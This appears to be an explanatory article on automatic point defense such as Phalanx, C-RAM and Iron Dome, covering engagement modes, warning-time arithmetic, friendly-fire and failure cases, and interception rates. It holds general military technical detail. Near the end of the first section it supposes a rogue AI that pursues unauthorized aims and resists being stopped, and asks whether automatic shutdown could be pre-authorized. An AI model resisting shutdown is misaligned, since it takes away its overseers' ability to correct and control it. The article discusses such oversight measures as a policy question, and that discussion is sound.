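# Automatic point defense against rockets, missiles and drones, and whether its logic extends to a rogue AI

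## What point defense is and how many seconds it has

Point defense protects a ship, a base or another small area against weapons that are about to strike it. Those weapons may be missiles, rockets, artillery shells, mortar rounds or drones, and the defender usually tries to shoot them down with a rapid-firing gun or a short-range missile. Many point defense systems have an automatic mode, in which a computer finds the target, tracks it, checks it against limits that people set beforehand and fires without waiting for anyone to approve the shot. Armed forces have accepted this for decades, mainly because there is so little time between detecting an incoming weapon and its impact.

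At about 11:30 p.m. local time on January 30, 2024, the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, fired one anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East. The destroyer USS Gravely shot it down about a mile away with its Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* describes this as the gun's first use in the conflict. CENTCOM reported no injuries or damage. Until then, American destroyers had stopped such missiles at eight miles or more, according to officials who spoke to CNN, as relayed in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives the speed of Houthi cruise missiles as around 1,100 kilometers an hour, or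 306 meters a second. At that speed, a missile crosses eight miles in 42 seconds and the last mile in a little over five.

According to Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a senior defense official confirmed the use of the gun and the approximate distance but declined to explain why the ship had not stopped the missile farther away with its other weapons. The War Zone's account also leaves open whether the gun fired by itself or on an operator's order. The episode is therefore good evidence of how little time a crew can have left, but it does not show how the crew and the computer divided the work. Such attacks have continued. Bahtic's *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (2026) reports that USS Spruance destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles on one deployment.

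### The engagement sequence and the operating modes

Soldiers use the terms "detect-to-engage" sequence and kill chain for the series of actions that ends in an attack on a target (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). For air defense, the sequence has six steps.

1. **Detect.** A radar sends out radio signals and picks up the echo of an object.
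2. **Track.** The computer opens a running record of that object, with its position, speed, course and assigned identity. The record itself is also called a track.
3. **Classify.** The system or the crew judges what the object is and whether it threatens anything.
4. **Decide.** Someone, or some rule, settles whether to shoot, at which target first and with what.
5. **Fire.** The gun or launcher shoots.
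6. **Assess.** The sensors check whether the target is gone, and if it is not, the sequence starts again from the decision.

Most systems classify targets by just two criteria, trajectory and velocity, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Crews add information about the flight paths of airliners and friendly aircraft to define zones in which the computer may shoot. Larger systems often have IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. A correct answer identifies a friend, but an aircraft that doesn't answer may be an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. SIPRI notes that IFF is uncommon on close-in weapons.

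The operating mode determines who takes the fourth step. In manual mode, an operator picks the target, orders the shot and manages the engagement, while the computer supplies the radar picture and helps with aiming. In semi-automatic mode, the computer detects, tracks and ranks targets and proposes one, but the system fires only after an operator approves. In automatic mode, the system carries out the whole sequence on targets that meet preset criteria, while an operator watches and can stop it. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15*, a fact sheet on the Phalanx gun, lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment among the functions that Phalanx performs by itself.

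The literature uses several sets of terms for the same thing. SIPRI speaks of a human "in the loop", who must approve each launch, and a human "on the loop", who supervises and can abort. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defense systems, distinguish only manual and automatic modes, and count an operator who chooses from a list of computer-suggested targets as manual. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, uses the Pentagon's terms, in which "semi-autonomous" describes a weapon, such as a heat-seeking missile, that homes in on a target a person has chosen. The term has little to do with semi-automatic mode. He would call an air defense in automatic mode a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", because a person activates it first and it then selects its own target. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous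 systems*, add that many writers reserve "autonomous" for machines with some ability to learn and call machines that follow complex rules "automated". By that usage Phalanx is automated, but in automatic mode it still selects its target only after a person has activated it.

It is hard to establish how often crews use the automatic mode. SIPRI assumes that close-in weapons normally run with a human on the loop, because they are the last line of defense, but says the available information is too scarce for detailed comparison. For longer-range systems, such as the American Patriot or the Israeli Iron Dome, the choice of mode depends on the threat and the circumstances.

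Automatic air defenses are common. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries that had them in 2017, 63 of which had deployed more than one type. Bode and Watts repeat the figure as 89 militaries. The count is an upper limit for point defense alone because it includes area defense, which protects a region, a fleet or a whole country, usually at longer range. One of SIPRI's examples of area defense is the Russian S-400, with a reported range of 250 kilometers. For close-in ship weapons, Bode and Watts cite an estimate of 2,000 systems in more than 45 states. The line between point and area defense is not sharp. SIPRI classes Iron Dome as area defense because it can cover a city or a border, although it intercepts short-range rockets with brief flights.

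Automatic air defense dates from the Second World War, when Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory built the first such system, the Mark 56. Research traces the US military's later interest in automating air defense to the Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic bombers. Missiles became an urgent concern for navies in 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying Soviet missiles. The United States then developed Phalanx and first installed it on an aircraft carrier in 1980.

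### How much time the defender has

The low flight of those missiles is the root of the problem. A ship's radar cannot see through the curve of the earth, so a missile a few meters above the water stays hidden until it is quite close. The distance follows from school geometry. From a height *h* above a sphere of radius *R*, the horizon lies about √(2*Rh*) away. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downward, which lets a radar see a little past the visible horizon, and engineers allow for this by treating the earth's radius as one third larger than it is. With that correction, and with *h* in meters, the horizon is 4.12√*h* kilometers away. The missile has a horizon of its own, and the two distances add up:

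*d* ≈ 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

For an antenna 20 meters above the water and a missile flying at 5 meters, the missile clears the radar horizon at 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 kilometers. A missile at 300 meters a second, just under the speed of sound and close to the Houthi figure, covers that distance in 92 seconds. A supersonic missile at 900 meters a second covers it in 31 seconds. These times are best cases because they assume that the radar picks the missile out of the wave clutter as soon as it clears the horizon.

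A taller mast extends the horizon only modestly, because the formula uses the square root of the antenna height. Doubling that height to 40 meters moves the horizon out to about 35 kilometers and adds 25 seconds of warning against the slower missile. A radar on a helicopter at 1,000 meters would detect the same missile at about 140 kilometers, nearly eight minutes before impact, provided the radar is powerful enough and a helicopter is in the air at the time.

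A missile's height can affect warning time more than its speed does. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of US forces in the Middle East, put the speed of the Houthis' anti-ship ballistic missiles at about 3,000 miles an hour in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, a transcript of a *60 Minutes* broadcast. That is more than four times the speed of their cruise missiles. But the captain of the destroyer USS Mason told the program that his crew sees the ballistic missiles one to two minutes before they arrive, about as much warning as a slow missile gives at the horizon. Ballistic missiles come down from a great height, so the curve of the earth does not hide them.

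Mortar rounds and short-range rockets also fly high, but over much shorter distances. Without air resistance, a projectile fired at an angle θ that lands at distance *R* stays in the air for

*T* = √(2*R* tan θ / *g*)

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. A mortar round fired at 45 degrees from 2 kilometers away takes 20 seconds, and at a steep 70 degrees it takes 33. A rocket fired at 45 degrees takes 32 seconds over 5 kilometers and 45 seconds over 10. Air resistance and the burn of the rocket motor shift these numbers somewhat without changing their order of magnitude. The defender does not get all of this time, because the radar must first follow part of the arc to work out where the projectile will land.

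| Threat | Part of the flight | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile, 300 m/s | From the radar horizon, 27.6 km | 92 s |
| Sea-skimming missile, 900 m/s | From the radar horizon, 27.6 km | 31 s |
| Sea-skimming missile, 300 m/s | Last 1.5 km | 5 s |
| Sea-skimming missile, 900 m/s | Last 1.5 km | 1.7 s |
| Mortar round, fired at 45° | Whole flight, 2 km | 20 s |
| Rocket, fired at 45° | Whole flight, 5 km | 32 s |
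| Rocket, fired at 45° | Whole flight, 10 km | 45 s |

### What a person can still do in that time

Point defense systems need some of these seconds to detect a target and respond. SIPRI gives six seconds from detection to missile launch for Rapier, a British ground-based system. For Goalkeeper, a Dutch ship gun, Seaforces Online's *Goalkeeper CIWS* gives 5.5 seconds from automatic detection to the kill of a missile flying at twice the speed of sound, with the gun firing as the missile closes from 1,500 to 300 meters. At about 680 meters a second, the missile covers that distance in 1.8 seconds, which leaves 3.7 seconds to detect, track, classify and aim. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because Rapier's ends at launch and Goalkeeper's includes destroying the target. Both come from trade and reference sites rather than published trials, so they are best treated as rough values.

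A person who waits for a light and presses a button when it comes on takes about a quarter of a second, which is quick enough for most of the cases in the table. But an air defense operator must also notice the track, judge what it is, perhaps ask someone, and choose a response. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* describes two decisions, whether to engage at all and with which weapon. Cooper told *60 Minutes* that a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to make them when a ballistic missile is coming, and the captain of the Mason gave the same range. That range is the time available, not a measurement of how long a sound decision takes, and a careful one might well take longer.

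The time available for such a decision also depends on how long the interceptor takes to reach its target. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives Sea Sparrow, long the standard short-range missile on NATO ships, a best range of 1.5 to 6.5 kilometers and a flight time of 6 to 25 seconds over those distances. Suppose a crew wants to hit the slower missile, the one at 300 meters a second, at the far end of that range. The attacker covers 7.5 kilometers during the interceptor's 25-second flight, so the crew must launch while it is still 14 kilometers away. It came over the horizon at 27.6 kilometers, which leaves 45 seconds between first sight and launch. If the machinery takes six of those seconds, the crew has 39 seconds to think. A decision of 9 to 15 seconds fits comfortably, and there may be time for a second shot if the first misses.

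The same plan fails against the missile at 900 meters a second, because the crew would have to launch while it was 29 kilometers away, before the radar could detect it. An interception is still possible at the near end of the range if the crew launches by the time the missile is 6.9 kilometers away, 23 seconds after it appears. The machinery takes six of those seconds, which leaves the crew 17. A captain who needs 15 seconds to decide can still order a launch, but there is no time for a second shot. Sea Sparrow is an old missile, and a faster interceptor would widen the margin, but the radar horizon would stay the same. Sea Sparrow's fire control was already automatic, and according to the National Academies the Navy manned it only so that someone could intervene.

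These calculations are for one missile. If several arrive together, the crew has to divide the same seconds among them. A captain who takes nine seconds per target can deal with four in the 39 seconds of the slower case, but only one in the 17 seconds of the faster case. According to Work, this is why Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's main air defense system for ships, have automatic modes, which were designed for raids large enough to overwhelm human operators. The speed of attackers and their number are therefore separate reasons to automate, and a large raid of slow drones can be a reason by number alone.

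A supersonic missile is within range of a Phalanx gun for only two to four seconds. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* puts the gun's range at just a couple of miles and the missile's speed at half a mile to one mile a second. An operator could press a stop button in that time, but would hardly have time to find out that something was wrong with the track and that there was good reason to press it. The US Navy describes the purpose of these weapons in similar terms in *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), which refers to "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

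Point defense has the least time on land, where active protection systems shoot down rockets and missiles in the last meters before they hit a tank. These systems work on the same principle as ship guns. According to a report cited by SIPRI, a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 meters away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond could stop a missile launched from 10 meters. All 17 models that SIPRI examined run the whole sequence on their own, because a person doesn't have time to authorize or even supervise a shot. The crew can switch off the whole system but can't stop individual shots.

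So the less time there is to respond, the earlier people have to make their decisions. Hours before an attack, a commander can choose the mode and enter the flight paths of friendly aircraft, and the crew can adjust the limits within which the computer may fire. With a minute left, an operator can check a track and approve or refuse a launch. When the threat is within a few kilometers, the operator can at most interrupt, and within a few hundred meters it is too late to do that.

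Bode and Watts argue that when a system runs at machine speed, a requirement for human approval before it attacks shrinks to a veto with a time limit, and the operator's control over the specific target becomes "meaningless". They are right about the lack of time, since nobody can deliberate about a target in two seconds. A US delegation to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, conceded that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any. But the delegation added that people can also exercise judgment through automation. Bode and Watts think control has to exist at the moment the weapon fires on a specific target, while the American view places much of it earlier, in the design of the weapon and the decision to switch it on within known limits. If the American view is right, adding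 an approval button to Phalanx would give the operator very little to decide. But that view is right only where those limits separate missiles from everything else, and a shortage of time doesn't guarantee that they do. Accepted automatic fire also depends on conditions such as a recognizable threat, a bounded place and errors with tolerable consequences.

This arrangement is a form of pre-delegation, in which people authorize a class of responses before any particular threat appears. It could also be used against a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and operators did not authorize and resists attempts to stop it. Its operators might authorize an automatic shutdown or disconnection in advance because an attack could happen too fast for them to respond. Is point defense a sound precedent for that?

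## How Phalanx and C-RAM decide to fire

Phalanx carries its search radar, tracking radar, computer and six-barrel gun on a single mount, and it can carry out an entire engagement without data from the rest of the ship. Because it receives so little outside data, it is fairly easy to trace the information behind each shot. The Navy designed it as a standalone weapon and put it to sea before Aegis was fully operational, Kunstmann writes. By 2007 some 22 navies had received about 900 of the guns, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*.

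### The steps of an engagement

The search radar scans continuously from the horizon to straight overhead and filters out echoes from stationary objects, which helps it distinguish a small missile from a coastline. In trials aboard the destroyer USS Bigelow in 1977, the system picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands, even under heavy jamming.

The computer then applies three tests to each track. The object must be getting closer, its speed must be between a lower and an upper limit, and it must be on a course that could hit the ship. Operators can adjust the speed limits within the range the system allows.

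The first and third tests come down to geometry. If **r** is the object's position as measured from the ship and **v** is its velocity relative to the ship, then

closing speed = −(**r** · **v**) / |**r**|

miss distance = |**r** × **v**| / |**v**|

A positive closing speed means that the object is approaching. The miss distance is how far from the ship it would pass if it flew straight on. But a missile flying at 300 meters a second, with a sideways acceleration of ten times gravity, can turn in a circle with a radius of about 900 meters, which is enough to change a near miss into a hit. The third test has to allow for such a turn, so an aircraft that only intends to fly past the ship can also satisfy the test. The Navy does not publish its thresholds, and these formulas show only the principle.

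In automatic mode, the computer ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 meters and opens fire at about 3,600, according to NavWeaps. A missile flying at 300 meters a second is about 30 seconds from impact when it is ranked and 12 seconds away when the gun fires. At 900 meters a second, those times fall to about ten and four seconds. Between ranking and firing, the tracking radar takes over and measures the target's position and speed more precisely, and the computer calculates where the missile will be when the bullets arrive.

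The gun fires 75 rounds a second. They leave the barrel at 1,113 meters a second and take at least 1.3 seconds to reach the gun's maximum effective range of 1,490 meters, so about 100 are in the air before the first one reaches that distance. The radar tracks both the bullets and the target. The computer measures the gap between them and shifts the aim to close it, as gunners used to do by eye. This method, called closed-loop spotting, compensates for wind or a slightly misaligned mount, but always with a delay, because each correction takes effect only when the next bullets arrive. Opening fire when the missile is 3,600 meters away gives the system time to correct its aim before the missile comes within effective range.

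The last step is kill assessment, in which the computer uses radar returns to judge whether the target is still coming, then either keeps firing or moves on to the next one. Later versions match the length of the burst to the type of target, because a full magazine holds only about 21 seconds of firing. Even after a successful kill, fragments of a supersonic missile may fly on and hit the ship. Defense Industry Daily suggests that the heavier bullets of the Goalkeeper gun may do more to prevent this.

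### What the tests leave out

All three tests concern the object's motion, so they don't establish who owns it or whether anyone is on board. The U.S. Navy fact sheet does not list an IFF query among the functions Phalanx performs by itself, which fits SIPRI's finding that IFF is uncommon on such weapons. According to the training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, larger ships may have a separate Ship Self-Defense System that combines IFF replies with radar tracks. The earliest versions of Phalanx were not connected to that system. Later ones are, but the connection alone doesn't guarantee that a friendly reply will stop the gun.

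The speed test works well for screening out birds, boats and helicopters, which are much slower than a missile. It does little to screen out a fast jet flying low toward the ship, and the fact sheet lists high-speed aircraft, along with anti-ship missiles, as targets of the automatic sequence. The current version adds an infrared camera for use against helicopters, drones and small boats, and low speed is no longer a sign that those targets are harmless.

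Anything else has to come from the crew, who control the gun from a panel near the mount or from the combat information center, where they monitor radar and direct the ship's weapons. In automatic mode, an operator can stop an engagement with a hold-fire control. In manual mode, which is called semi-automatic in other air defenses, the computer still finds and evaluates the target and displays a recommendation to fire, but the operator has to fire the gun. The operator's approval is useful only if the operator has information the computer lacks, for example that a friendly aircraft is due to pass. In stand-by, the gun has power but cannot engage anything.

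### How the gun changed on land

In 2004 General Peter Schoomaker, the US Army's chief of staff, asked for a better way to protect American troops in Iraq from mortars and rockets. The Army responded with C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), which connects a land version of Phalanx to other radars. The first two systems reached Iraq in May 2005.

A ship's gun is mounted on the ship it protects, so an object approaching the gun is also approaching the ship. But a mortar round can hit a base without coming near the gun. C-RAM therefore uses two separate radars, the Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar and the Firefinder, to detect a round in flight and trace where it came from. According to Defense Industry Daily, software predicts the flight path, ranks the targets, sets off alarms so people can take cover, and directs the gun's search.

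The ammunition changed as well. At sea, the gun fires solid tungsten rounds, which can travel 5,500 meters and normally fall into the water. Over a base or a town, rounds that missed could hit people, so the land version fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves if they hit nothing. This reduces the danger on the ground, but fragments still fall.

Friendly helicopters and transport planes use the same sky as the mortar rounds, and a burst aimed correctly at a round can hit a helicopter beyond it, so someone has to keep the line of fire clear. The Army runs C-RAM with software adapted from the command network of its short-range air defense battalions, which already connects their sensors and weapons.

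How much of that clearance happens shot by shot is uncertain. NavWeaps describes C-RAM itself as authorizing the gun to fire once it has detected a round, which leaves open whether an operator must also approve. An operator would have time to do so. A mortar round fired from 2,000 meters away spends 20 seconds in the air, and one type of C-RAM ammunition takes 3.7 seconds to reach that distance, which is its maximum useful range. That leaves about 16 seconds for detection, calculation and any human decision. The operator would also have less to check than at sea. Hardly anything friendly flies like a mortar round, so it would be enough to check that no aircraft is in the way.

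NavWeaps also describes sending a drone with laser-guided munitions to kill whoever fired the round. This step goes beyond point defense because it targets people, and it needs a separate justification. There is little public evidence of how well the gun performs. Successful interceptions have been reported in Iraq, but Taiwan dropped a planned purchase in 2020 after the Pentagon told it that no evaluation test data existed, according to Defense Industry Daily.

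### A success at close range

The missile that USS Gravely's Phalanx intercepted in January 2024 came within about a mile of the ship, which is a normal working distance for this gun. A nautical mile is 1,852 meters, only a little more than the gun's maximum effective range. The missile got that close because the ship's longer-range defenses had failed to stop it or had not engaged it, so the distance is little evidence against Phalanx. The official who spoke to Navy Times rejected the idea that the Houthis had become more sophisticated. Whichever mode the gun was in, the target was easy to classify because it was a fast object closing on the ship in an area where the Houthis had been firing missiles for months.

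### The gun that stayed in stand-by

On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The ship fired no weapons. The Los Angeles Times article *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reports that the captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic mode it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile.

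Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released to a records requester, found that the gun was in stand-by throughout the attack, not even in manual. Its operator had left for the toilet at about 8:50 p.m., and nobody went to look for him until 9:04. By then the crew had been following the Mirage on radar for several minutes. At 9:03 a radar operator asked to send a warning by radio, and the officer in charge told him to wait. Nobody in the combat information center noticed when the plane turned toward the ship at 9:05. The plane fired its first missile at about 9:07, and the missile hit at about 9:09. A lookout's call of an inbound missile reached the bridge but not the officer in charge.

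Sharp concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. A more cautious analysis from the U.S. Naval Institute gives Phalanx a chance only if the crew had both selected automatic mode and turned the ship broadside to the attack, but Stark held its course to the end. The ship needed to turn because the missiles came from 30 degrees left of the bow, close to the edge of the area that the gun could not reach. Phalanx faces the stern on this class of frigate and can turn about 150 degrees to either side, so its arc ends almost exactly there.

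The gun may also have been faulty. It had intermittently failed a test because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it for calibration since March 22. Unnamed officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* were troubled that no alarm had sounded, since the gun should have given one even in manual mode. The finding that it was in stand-by explains much of this, but perhaps not all. According to the Naval Institute's analysis, Phalanx also searches for targets in stand-by, and there is no sign that it detected the missiles. Such faults were fairly common. NavWeaps cites Navy records showing that Phalanx was available only 72 to 81 percent of the time from 1997 to 1999.

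Brindel's worry about automatic mode was reasonable. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, and a low, fast jet could pass all three of the gun's tests. A crew that can't trust the gun to spare a harmless aircraft has a good reason to leave it off, but then has to notice an attack in time to switch it on. The weakness in the tests therefore contributes both to shooting at harmless aircraft and to failing to stop real attacks. It doesn't excuse Stark's crew, who could have sent a warning, aimed a fire-control radar at the plane or turned the ship without risking shooting anyone down. Three days earlier, the destroyer USS Coontz had radioed an approaching Mirage, turned broadside and readied a missile, and the pilot never turned toward the ship.

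### The gun that fired at the wrong target

During the Gulf War of 1991, an Iraqi Silkworm missile flew toward the battleship USS Missouri, which was sailing with the frigate USS Jarrett and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester. Gloucester shot it down with a missile. According to a post on RallyPoint, a forum for service members, Jarrett's Phalanx fired at Missouri's chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips released as a decoy. In the usual account, the gun was in automatic mode and some of its rounds struck Missouri. A forum post is weak evidence for the details, but the Defense Department's list of friendly-fire cases in that war, GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, includes one involving a Phalanx.

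If that account is right, the computer accepted a friendly decoy as a threat, and the gun fired with a friendly ship in the path of its bullets. It is unclear how chaff passed the speed test, since a settled cloud only drifts with the wind. The cartridges that release it move much faster in their first seconds, which may partly explain it. Even if the target had been a real missile, bullets that missed it could have hit Missouri, because the three tests check only the target, not what lies behind it.

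The other well-known case happened on June 4, 1996, during a naval exercise in the Pacific. A US Navy A-6 attack plane was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri to shoot at, and the ship's Phalanx shot down the plane. Its two crew members ejected, and the destroyer rescued them. A Japanese navy official first suggested a mechanical problem (*Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter*, The Virginian-Pilot, 1996). But the Japanese investigation found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to catch the mistake (*Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese*, The Virginian-Pilot, 1996).

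The gun was in manual mode, with its radar locked on the plane instead of the target, according to National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy’s Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun*. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, a user-edited entry, puts the plane at 200 meters above the sea and 340 knots, with a target 18 centimeters in diameter and two meters long some 5.5 to 6 kilometers behind it. The radar's lock on the plane is easy to understand, because the plane was much larger than the target and arrived first. It was also closing fast and had to pass near the ship to bring the target within range.

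At 340 knots, the target was 31 to 34 seconds behind the plane. The officer could have waited about half a minute for the plane to get clear, and in this exercise the delay would have endangered nobody. He knew that a friendly aircraft was out there, information the computer lacked, but the gun was already aimed at that aircraft when he gave the order to fire.

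## How Iron Dome chooses which rockets to intercept

Phalanx fires at objects coming toward its own ship. Iron Dome, Israel's defense against short-range rockets, protects whole towns, so its computer has to work out where each rocket will land. If a rocket is heading for a field or the sea, the crew can let it fall. Israel deployed the first units in 2011, according to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A battery has a radar, a battle management computer and three or four launchers, each holding up to 20 Tamir interceptor missiles. One battery can defend up to 150 square kilometers.

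### From radar echo to launch

Most of the rockets are unguided. Once the motor burns out, only gravity and air resistance affect the rocket's flight, so a computer can calculate where it will land from a short stretch of its path. Radar measures the rocket's position repeatedly, and the computer finds the ballistic path that best fits those measurements and extends it to the ground. Because no measurement is exact, the result is an area rather than a point. *The Irony of the Iron Dome*, a law article by Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016), calls this area the "polygon" and explains that the system intercepts the rocket if the polygon includes places where civilians live.

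If it does, the computer marks the rocket as a threat. Within a few seconds it considers more than 800 possible interceptions for each target, according to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*. These differ in the launcher, the interceptor and the meeting point. The computer looks for one that destroys the rocket outside the protected area, respects no-fire zones and keeps clear of friendly aircraft. After launch, the ground radar guides the Tamir interceptor until its own radar finds the target. Its warhead then explodes close by and sprays the rocket with fragments.

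In a public interview transcribed in CSIS's *Missile Defense in Israel* (2023), Moshe Patel, director of the Israel Missile Defense Organization, gave an example of how this selection saves interceptors. Militants had just fired almost 1,500 rockets in a few days. At least a quarter landed inside Gaza and others fell into the sea, and Israel fired no interceptors at any of them.

### What a small measurement error does

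Take a rocket fired at 45 degrees toward a point 10 kilometers away, and ignore air resistance. It leaves the launcher at 313 meters a second, moves horizontally at 221 meters a second and lands after 45 seconds. Suppose the computer makes its first prediction ten seconds into the flight, with 35 seconds left:

predicted distance = distance covered so far + horizontal speed × time left

If a rocket has 35 seconds left to fly and its horizontal speed is measured 10 meters a second too low, an error of less than 5 percent, the predicted impact point falls 10 × 35 = 350 meters short. An equal error in the vertical speed moves the point by about the same distance, because it changes the predicted flight time.

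Suppose the rocket will land 150 meters inside the edge of a town, but the computer predicts an impact 200 meters outside and recommends holding fire. With the opposite error, a rocket headed for a field 200 meters outside the town appears to be headed 150 meters inside it, and the battery wastes an interceptor.

Tracking the rocket for longer makes the prediction much more accurate. For a radar that measures at a steady rate, doubling the tracking time cuts the error in speed by almost two thirds. After 20 seconds of tracking, the error of 10 meters a second would typically have shrunk to 3.5. With 25 seconds left, an error of that size shifts the predicted impact point by only about 90 meters. But every second spent tracking leaves less time for the interceptor to reach the rocket and for any human decision.

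The alternative is to draw the protected zone larger than the town. A margin of 350 meters around a circular town with a radius of 2 kilometers enlarges the zone by 38 percent. If rockets fall evenly over the area, the battery also fires 38 percent more interceptors. The extra launches are usually worthwhile, because failing to intercept a rocket that hits the town may kill people. Armstrong suggests in *The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel* that such margins may explain why the Israeli military counted 35 percent of arriving rockets as threats in 2012 but only 24 percent in 2014.

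The Conversation describes mistakes unrelated to margins, in which Iron Dome fired at machine-gun bullets and at mortar shells that were landing outside Israel.

### Who makes the decision to launch

Public accounts disagree about whether a person approves each launch. An undated account in Defense Update describes approval most clearly. In that account, the computer proposes a plan to the operator and fires as soon as the operator approves it. The operator can also pick another plan or assign a launcher by hand. This arrangement would be semi-automatic mode.

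Other writers describe a much smaller role for the operator. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg classed Iron Dome as autonomous in 2016. Rapaport wrote in *The Dome vs. the Qassam* (2019) that "the lion's share of the interception process is automatic". Some time after October 2023, the legal scholar Tal Mimran called it "the closest system you have to real automation" in AFCEA's *Iron Dome and the Next Anti-Missile Weapon*. But the same article describes the computer as recommending that its operators save ammunition.

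Patel, who was better placed to know than any of them, said in May 2023 that the designers had originally thought an operator would have no time to intervene, but that the system does allow it. The computer recommends shooting or holding fire. An operator can force a launch with only a 50 percent chance of success, or forbid one that the computer rates as certain to succeed. According to press reports that Armstrong cites, operators used the system contrary to its launch policy about 65 times in 2014. Patel did not explain what happens if the operator does nothing, so it is unclear whether missiles launch unless the operator vetoes them or only with the operator's consent.

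Reports from the 2026 war with Iran do not settle this because they concern a different decision, the choice between Iron Dome and Israel's longer-range defenses. All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* (2026) describes that choice as "largely automated", under a policy the air force sets by considering its interceptor stocks and which batteries are operating. Patel gave much the same description three years earlier, and added that an operator could order a second interceptor from another system to be safe.

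Arutz Sheva's *מהבהוב במסך ועד לחיצת הכפתור* ("From a blip on the screen to the press of the button"), an undated Hebrew report, describes a crew in the Golan Heights that does considerably more by hand. The soldiers compare altitude, speed, heading and origin to tell a drone from a bird, while the computer helps plan the interception. But people have more to judge with a drone than with a rocket, because a drone doesn't follow a ballistic path.

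The division of work between computer and operator probably changes with the threat, as SIPRI found for longer-range systems generally. Against rockets, the computer selects the targets and a person can overrule it. It is unclear whether someone must also press a button for each launch, but this may make little difference. As with Phalanx, approval adds little unless the operator knows something the computer doesn't, and nobody can calculate an impact point by hand in the seconds available. In the 2019 fighting that Rapaport describes, militants fired 117 rockets in one hour, an average of one every 31 seconds, and rockets tend to come in bursts.

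### How many rockets it stops

Israel usually reports success as a share of the rockets that Iron Dome tried to stop. In the 2014 war, militants launched about 4,500 rockets and mortar rounds. Israel identified about 800 as threats to populated areas and shot down 735, according to CSIS. That is 92 percent of the threats and 16 percent of everything launched.

The rate was lower at first. Shapir, an Israeli defense analyst, calculated 77 percent for a round of fighting in March 2012. Rapaport reports that the requirement at the start of development was only 70 percent. The latest figure is 98 or even 99 percent, which Yuval Steinitz, chairman of the manufacturer Rafael, gave in May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Iron Dome nearly 99% effective against incoming missiles, maker Rafael's chairman says*.

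| Fighting | Launched | Reported success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | 173 rockets, 37 mortar shells | 56 of 73 engaged (77%) | Shapir |
| November 2012 | 1,506 rockets | 85% of about 400 threats | CSIS; Armstrong |
| Summer 2014 | About 4,500 rockets and mortar rounds | 735 of about 800 threats (92%) | CSIS |
| May 2019 | 690 rockets | Over 90% of threats; 35 missed | Rapaport |
| May 2021 | Over 4,000 rockets | 90%, or 1,428 of 1,500 threats (95%) | CSIS |
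| October 2023 to May 2026 | About 40,000 rockets | 98–99% | The Straits Times |

Steinitz also said that Iron Dome had intercepted "most" of the 40,000 rockets that Hamas and Hezbollah had fired since October 2023. This is hard to reconcile with other counts. In May 2023, Patel put the total number of interceptions at almost 5,000, and The Jerusalem Post's *From first intercept to 10,000 combat intercepts* (2026) put it at more than 10,000 in April 2026. The difference is a little over 5,000, about an eighth of 40,000. Unless the newspaper's total was far too low, Steinitz must have meant most of the rockets that Iron Dome tried to stop. His interception rate is also the manufacturer's own claim, and it does not apply to long-range ballistic missiles. Fetter and Wright (2025) independently estimated that Israel stopped 80 to 85 percent of the ballistic missiles it engaged in one 2024 attack.

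### What counts as an interception

An interceptor can explode beside a rocket and tear open its casing but leave the warhead intact, so that it still falls on the town. Theodore Postol, a professor of science, technology and security policy at MIT, argued in 2014 that this usually happened. Tucker (2014) reports in *This Scientist Explains Why Israel's Iron Dome Is Overrated* that Postol thought the 90 percent claim amounted to fraud. His own estimate was under 5 percent, according to JTA (2014).

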